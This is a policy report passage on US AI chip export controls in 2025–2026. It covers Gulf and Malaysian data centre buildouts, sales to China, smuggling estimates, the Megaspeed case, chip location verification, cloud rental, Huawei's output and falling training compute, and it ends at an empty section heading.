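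The first approvals were much smaller than the plan. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and urges the department to publish these requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators know what to expect.

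By total processing performance (TPP), 35,000 GB300s equal about 135,000 H100s. This overstates their value for training, because the GB300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and developers usually train at higher precision. At 16 bits, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Running at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, 35,000 GB300s could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, well above the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 for a controlled model.

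In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, the group of closer partners that BIS had exempted from the 2023 licence requirement. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence, but will lose that freedom in 2027 unless it changes its structure. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside capital, and possibly American control, would help G42 keep its access to chips. The 2027 deadline restores some of the influence over G42 that the United States lost when it dropped the licence requirement.

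The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, changed plans for the campus more than any export rule did. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the 5 gigawatts over several sites instead of one campus of 10 square miles. They are considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some added protection at its current site, near an air base that hosts American troops. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

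No part of Stargate UAE was reported to be running by late October. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts. Smaller clusters may be further along. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes an expansion by Aleria, another Emirati company, that also includes a new data centre in the United States.

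### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025, the month President Trump visited the Gulf. According to Egan, the accompanying Saudi-American AI deals included more than $80 billion of investment in both directions, across several agreements between companies. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

Saudi Arabia had far less than that in 2026. Hancock cites official figures for data centres of every kind, with capacity of 68 megawatts in 2021 and 467 megawatts in early 2026. Saudi Arabia has not joined group A:5, so Humain still needs licences. Soliman expects Humain to bring in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. Humain also needs their money, because the Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on its funding. Humain is seeking $2.5 billion for data centres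 and hopes to list its shares by 2029.

Humain's recent contracts are small compared with its targets. An expanded agreement with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, would add up to 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 processors, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026. At the same number of processors per megawatt, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 64,000.

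In November Humain signed deals to borrow up to $667 million from a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Up to $293 million was for processors drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million was for power lines and substations that could serve 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Nexithon interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. Humain might also have started with the grid because it expected its chips to arrive slowly and grids take years to build.

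| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Lead company | G42 | Humain |
| Planned capacity | 5 GW, of which 1 GW in the first phase | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |
| Approved in November 2025 | up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| Licence needed in autumn 2026? | not for G42, until 2027 | yes |
| Progress by autumn 2026 | first 200 MW due in 2026 | AMD systems running; first of the 84 MW of Nvidia systems due |

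The AMD systems went live by the end of August and serve customers inside and outside the kingdom, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon also planned to open its Saudi cloud service in 2026. The cloud company Nebius is Humain's first customer for another large campus at Neom on the Red Sea coast, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

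### The programme for exporting complete AI systems

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications such as software for hospitals or schools. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it wants. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. In October 2025 Commerce asked industry to comment on the program's design.

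The programme aims to get American technology into other countries before Chinese suppliers can, a goal Nvidia and Microsoft had invoked in opposing the diffusion rule. Licensing still applies, because the order requires every package to comply with export controls. The main Gulf agreements were made before the programme existed. CSET has called for moving from such individual deals to a general framework for building AI infrastructure abroad.

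### Chip sales to China

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 limits. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent share, and the next month BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review.

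The H200 has about the same TPP as an H100 and nearly seven times that of an H20. IFP, a think tank, explains that American officials must refuse a Chinese order for chips if they judge that filling it would take chips away from American customers.

By late 2026 China's government was also holding back imports. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. Under this report's usual assumptions, 10,000 H200s can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. All 600,000 in one cluster could perform about 1.8 × 10^27, more than any Tier 2 company could have performed with the chips the diffusion rule allowed it.

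### Where the computing power is

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the total added since 2022 went there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10 per cent, including its own chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier estimate based on a list of known clusters, put 75 per cent of the clusters' performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Epoch AI noted in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based partly on Epoch's data, gives the European Union less than 5 per cent and the rest of the world 5 per cent. The customs data imply a larger combined share for the two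 groups, about 18 per cent, possibly because lists of known clusters miss smaller sites.

The American share of added computing power rose after the diffusion rule's limits disappeared. It was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's customs data. The report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 per cent by number but only 10 per cent by performance, and attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips and to the export controls.

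The first phase of Stargate UAE would be small relative to the world's AI computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026. Together they represent about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies a world total of roughly 44 million. If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE hold 64,000 GB300s, they will add about 250,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.6 per cent of that total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single site planned for OpenAI will reach 5.1 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028.

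### Malaysia and its neighbours

Malaysia became the main data centre market in Southeast Asia while its companies could still import advanced chips without a licence. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the sector since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the government approved another 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, 35 per cent of all the investment it approved in that period. Much of the construction is in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore.

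In November 2026 a minister counted 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts. That is nearly five times that of the planned Abu Dhabi campus, but actual consumption is probably far lower. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may contract for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, and may set aside half of it for Chinese clients.

Chinese companies that were barred from buying advanced chips rented them from other companies. Megaspeed of Singapore bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rental market as a loophole that Washington moved to close that November.

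The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor across all industries in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Some data centres in the country mainly host social media and online shops, which do not need large numbers of advanced chips.

### How much the controls explain

The three groups of countries faced very different rules, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what the controls did.

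| Group | Licence for a buyer with no Chinese parent | Growth in large clusters | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | needed from November 2023; G42 exempt from July 2026 | big plans from May 2025, little running yet | cheap energy, state money, war |
| Malaysia and neighbours | not needed until November 2026 | fast, mostly in Malaysia | land and power near Singapore, Chinese customers |
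| Close allies | not needed | small share of the world total | cost and speed of power, few large local developers |

The case that the controls moved clusters from the Gulf to Southeast Asia rests mostly on timing. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, made this case in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* when the diffusion rule came out. He said that after Washington began requiring licences for chip exports to the Gulf in 2023, there were many reports of companies building data centres in places such as Malaysia and using them remotely. Trade data fit this account. 3DTested notes that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia soared in December 2023, the month after the new licence requirements took effect.

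However, besides requiring licences for the Gulf, the 2023 rule stopped Nvidia from selling the A800 and H800 in China and barred Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their foreign sites. Both restrictions gave Chinese developers a reason to rent computing power in Malaysia, even if no Gulf project had moved. The December surge therefore looks more like an effect of the controls on China than of those on the Gulf.

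Malaysia's growth also began before the rules. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much land and power, and Johor took much of the business. Thailand and Indonesia were as free to import chips as Malaysia but attracted less of the business. Malaysia's boom in AI clusters was possible because chips could be exported there without a licence, and demand from Chinese customers barred from buying chips made it larger, but neither factor explains why it happened in Johor.

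Licensing certainly caused delay in the Gulf, where six months passed between the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus and the Commerce Department's approval of the first 35,000 chips for G42. But construction takes longer than that, and at full size the campus could use a quarter as much power as the Emirates currently do, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Even if chips had been unlimited in May 2025, there would have been few places to install them. Saudi data centre capacity grew sevenfold between 2021 and 2026, so the licence requirement evidently did not stop ordinary data centres from being built.

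Close allies are the best evidence that unrestricted access to chips is not enough to get large clusters built. Companies in Germany, France and Japan could import as many H100s as they could pay for throughout the period, yet all three countries remained marginal as locations for large clusters. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) warn in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

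Customers and finance explain much of the remaining pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies build mostly in the United States, and when they look abroad it is often because they cannot get power quickly enough at home. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as competing for this overflow. Egan says such countries offer energy, capital and flexible regulation.

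The war has made the Gulf a less attractive place to build data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide expansion of computing, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

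BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so it could have affected where clusters were built only through expectations. Companies had reason to act on its limits only between January and May 2025, and some apparently did so in Malaysia. Notebookcheck reports that the country imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the class that includes the H100, from January to April, 32 per cent more than in all of 2024. Monthly imports rose from $627 million in February to $2.74 billion in April, just before exporters would have had to comply. Chips bought before then would not have counted against Malaysia's allocation. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of a server, $6.45 billion would have bought about 160,000, more than three times that allocation.

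Buyers may have had other motives, such as the prospect of US chip tariffs and smuggling checks, and Nvidia was shipping a new generation of chips. Some hardware also left Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Still, the rule's most likely effect during its four months was to bring more chips into a Tier 2 country, the opposite of what BIS intended.

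Expectations about American controls seem to have mattered again in November 2026, when new controls were still only a possibility. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, although an investigation into smuggling had also alarmed the industry.

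### Which foreign clusters train frontier models

Developers seldom disclose where they trained a model, so the location of frontier training is harder to establish than the location of chips. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* calculates that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, but it assigns each model to its developer's country. A model that Alibaba trained in Johor would count as Chinese, and one that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would count as American.

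Southeast Asia has the best-supported case of offshore frontier training. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres there to get access to Nvidia chips. The companies rented capacity abroad because of American export controls.

The Gulf projects seem to be mainly for running finished models. According to The Straits Times, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive talks about exporting AI services. Humain also emphasizes access for businesses and developers in its public statements, though the American customer taking 50 megawatts of its new capacity could use it to train models or to run them.

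If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE hold 64,000 GB300s, they could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day training run. That is five times the level at which the diffusion rule would have required an approved operator in Abu Dhabi to get permission to train a closed model. Without that rule, any restriction on training there would have to come from the conditions the Commerce Department attached to its approvals, and the department has not published those conditions.

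## How smuggling, rented computing, Chinese chips and cheaper training weakened the controls

The limits described so far applied to chips that companies bought openly. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese developers also got computing power from smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and processors made by Huawei. In the same years, developers everywhere learned to train a model of a given quality with fewer operations, so they could train better models with the same chips.

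### How many chips reached China unlawfully

Nobody keeps a public count of smuggled chips, so researchers work from court cases, press investigations and dealers' advertisements. The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the time and 3 per cent of the world's. It is also three times the roughly 220,000 H100 equivalents that China had legally imported as H20s before the United States restricted that chip.

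Epoch AI combined two estimates of smuggling. One was based on indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents were diverted from legitimate trade or disappeared. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter had been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This produced an estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents.

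The other estimate is based on sales by dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it put at about 200 to 12,000. It then added an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports, which brought the estimate to 700,000.

The two results are close, but both rest on guesses with a wide range. Total smuggling would be eight times as large if 10 per cent of it has come to light as it would be if 80 per cent has.

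| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two later estimates draw on the first, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earliest, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward to 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count dealers, so an error in the original approach would affect all three.

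Documents that name particular chips account for far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in the seven months to January 2026. C4ADS says its totals are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly.

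All the estimates are consistent with rapid growth in smuggling. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early IAPS study, described smuggling as limited but said it might increase. Epoch AI's estimates rise from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Tighter rules were partly responsible for the growth, because Chinese buyers who could no longer get an H20 legally had more reason to pay a smuggler for a better chip.

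In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. It accuses them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI equates this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100 equivalents. For servers that reached China, the indictment gives a value only for April and May 2025, $510 million. In a much smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China.

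If one developer had 141,000 H100 equivalents in a single cluster, they could perform 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days by the method used throughout this reference, which is well within the range of frontier training runs. But much of the trade is in small lots. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s are far too few for a frontier run. Companies can still use scattered chips for experiments and for serving customers, which can leave their best clusters free for training.

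### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and others, became the best-known case of suspected diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* traces it to 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly B200s, a newer chip than the H100, and Epoch AI equates them to 111,000 H100s.

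The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some could have been in storage or at sites outside the count, and Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complied with American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

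The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, and Singapore began its own. On 23 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. BIS can add a company to the list without finding that it diverted goods.

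The listing came 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four government departments had wanted the company listed for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the delay to the Commerce Department, which issues the listings. By November the case had also become a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, resigned, and returned to his post on the day of the filing.

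An Entity List designation can cut off spare parts and new supplies, but it does not bring back chips that have already left. The local response may matter more for the servers still in Malaysia. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

### Checking where chips are

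Megaspeed's chips went uncounted for so long because nobody regularly checks where exported chips are. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have BIS require that advanced chips be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. The most practical method, which BIS had already suggested in the diffusion rule, is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a secure server nearby.

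The method uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could respond that quickly to a server in Singapore, but a chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds over fibre. The chip must sign its response with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that no other machine can respond in its place.

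A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because an honest operator's network may be congested. BIS or the chipmaker would need trusted servers within a few hundred kilometres of every large data centre. Chips already sold would need new software, and the owner of a smuggled chip could hide its location by keeping it offline. A missing reply would still be useful if the seller had a list of the chips that should respond. Fifty thousand missing replies from Megaspeed's sites would have given a much earlier warning than a stocktake.

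In-person inspections have limits too. Epoch AI's list of cases includes 2,400 chips that a broker sold to a Chinese appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia's own staff inspected the site.

Verification might also reduce American companies' sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing proposals in Congress for tracking chips. Buyers in other countries could have similar doubts about a processor that reports to an American server. Location checks also find only chips that have moved, so a processor in Johor that trains a model for a company in Shanghai would pass.

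### Training on rented chips

Alibaba and ByteDance used data centres in Southeast Asia, and other Chinese organisations also sought computing abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s from a cloud company in Japan, under a contract worth $1.2 billion. Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The companies' rental deals were legal when they made them.

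The Tencent deal is large enough to matter for frontier training. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so 15,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 1.05 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, just above the diffusion rule's threshold for a controlled model. No public evidence shows that Tencent has used the chips for a single run of that size, and it may have rented them to serve users of its existing models.

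A Chinese company got computing power by contract from chips in Japan, even though Japan's government was among the most trusted under the diffusion rule and there was little risk that anyone would ship the chips on to China.

The total amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is unknown, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates an upper limit. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts those that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, and those set aside for the leading American laboratories. This leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. Most of these presumably serve other customers, but if Chinese developers had rented a tenth of them, they would have had 900,000 H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled.

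The supply chain for rented chips could involve companies under American sanctions. Asia Times describes a newspaper investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but did not list Aivres. Reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records and contracts and found servers that ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used. Aivres reportedly also supplied Megaspeed.

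For a developer planning a frontier run, renting was better than smuggling in clear ways: the chips came in complete clusters with fast links and the manufacturer's support, and no one risked prison. But the US government could end it. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity on contracts of five to seven years. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for large-scale rental of this kind, and a former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. If Chinese demand accounts for close to that share, rental was a major source of computing power for Chinese developers and had been about to grow.

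### Huawei's output

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 chips are equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

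High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's chip production. Half of the company's processors for 2026 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. Of the rest, Epoch AI expects about 510,000 to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and 240,000 to use high-bandwidth memory made in China. A third of the year's output would therefore rely on parts that BIS tried to keep out of China in December 2024. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

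Huawei's individual chips also lag behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Export controls bar Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

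The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures imply a smaller gap, since a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia will sell in 2026. But Huawei is far from even that increase, and both analyses conclude that it cannot replace American suppliers this decade.

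Huawei sells most of its AI chips in China. It expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on existing orders for one new model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Chinese developers want more chips than they can get, so each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026, then withdrew the statement within a day. Those chips would have been equivalent to fewer than 3,000 Nvidia H100s. US guidance on Ascend chips, issued the same month, gave foreign buyers a legal reason for caution, but the shortage alone would have kept sales small. Microsoft and Nvidia had warned that countries denied American chips would turn to China, but this had not happened on any significant scale by late 2026.

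### Whether a frontier cluster could run on Chinese chips

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, already holds Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The current total is 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 30 per cent utilisation, which Huawei has reported for a large training run, 81,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The chips are spread across several buildings, though, and it is not clear that anyone uses them for a single run.

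Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has done something smaller but better documented. It announced in 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese processors. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, a design that engineers call a mixture of experts. With the formula from the diffusion rule and Meituan's figure of 35 trillion tokens:

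6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 older Ascend 910B-class processors would need about 33 days to train LongCat, and he considers Meituan's account technically consistent. In independent tests, LongCat performs at the level of small or mid-range American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, below the leading systems.

He then asks what it would take to train Kimi K3, a much stronger Chinese model from Moonshot. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so he uses LongCat's figure and estimates 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish the run in about 49 days, or from 33 to 146 days depending on faults and utilisation. A cluster of 27,000 could finish it in about 90 days.

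By the same calculation, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 112,000 Ascend 950DTs, roughly a third of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could therefore assemble a frontier cluster from its own chips if one company got priority over nearly all other buyers. That company would need the chips for far longer than 90 days, because the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model.

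Chinese developers evidently still prefer Nvidia. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in training and three to five in running a finished model, since training requires more raw arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to keep their Nvidia hardware for the most important runs.

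### Fewer operations for the same result

Chip limits weaken even if no one evades them, because developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Egan uses an older estimate of a slower decline, in which the computing power needed halves every eight months, or falls a little less than threefold a year.

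The difference compounds quickly. Suppose a government capped a country at 50,000 H100s, as the diffusion rule's basic allocation did, and never changed the figure. In 90 days those chips perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. After two years of sixfold gains, the same operations produce a model that would once have taken 6 × 6 = 36 times as many:

36 × (1.5 × 10^26) = 5.4 × 10^27 operations

At the start of the two years, a developer would have needed 1.8 million H100s to train that model in 90 days. At Egan's rate the gain is eightfold, so the developer would have needed 400,000. In both cases the cap is unchanged, but it permits a far more capable model than the officials who set it had in mind.

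The calculation also runs the other way. A model that once took 10^26 operations needs fewer chips each year:

| Time since the first such model | H100s for a 90-day run, sixfold gains a year | H100s for a 90-day run, halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32,500 | 32,500 |
| One year | 5,400 | 11,500 |
| Two years | 900 | 4,100 |

After two years at the faster rate, a company could train the model with about half of the 1,700 H100s that the diffusion rule let anyone in its second tier buy each year without a licence. These rates are averages over many models and methods, and a newcomer benefits only if it knows the methods, some of which developers keep secret.

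Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations each, which suggests how far the compute needed for training has fallen. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the models' training compute were typically too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability.

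The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN saw the figure as very bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only clusters too small to attract attention. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's wording covers only "most" models, so its largest ones may have exceeded 10^26. His reading is fair, but a threshold set there to catch the next generation would still miss most of Anthropic's models.

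### Copying other models and spreading a run over several sites

Distillation further lowers the cost of training for developers who are behind. They send questions to a strong model, collect its answers and train their own model on them, using a fraction of the computing power needed to train the original. Chip controls do not prevent this, because the strong model runs on its owner's chips and the customer receives only text. The diffusion rule had a provision on models trained with other models' data, but it covered only exports of weights, so it would not have stopped a developer in Shanghai from collecting answers over the internet.

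Distillation has limits. A leading company can close the accounts of customers it catches collecting answers on a large scale. Distillation also requires an existing model to learn from, so it helps a developer follow closely behind the frontier much more than it helps anyone pass it. DeepSeek's R1, which may have drawn on OpenAI's o1, roughly matched that model but did not surpass it.

Developers can also split a training run between data centres, which makes it harder to detect and lets them combine clusters that are too small on their own. But sending data between sites can slow training. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and sending them over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If the sites exchanged that much after every training step, the chips would be idle most of the time. Engineers can instead let each site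 train its own copy for many steps and merge the copies occasionally, though this may make the model somewhat worse and is harder to get right for large models.

China is investing in links between data centres. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by Introl, a company that sells data centre services, describes a network between 40 cities that was activated in December 2025. Its operators claim it achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That claim concerns the network in general and is not evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model across those cities.

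Training a model across several sites would have weakened some American rules more than others. The diffusion rule counted all the chips a company owned in a country, so dividing a cluster between sites there would not have lowered the count. The 2024 proposal to require reports on foreign customers' training runs relied on an interim definition that covered only clusters in one data centre, so a customer could have escaped it by using two.

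### What limits on chips still do

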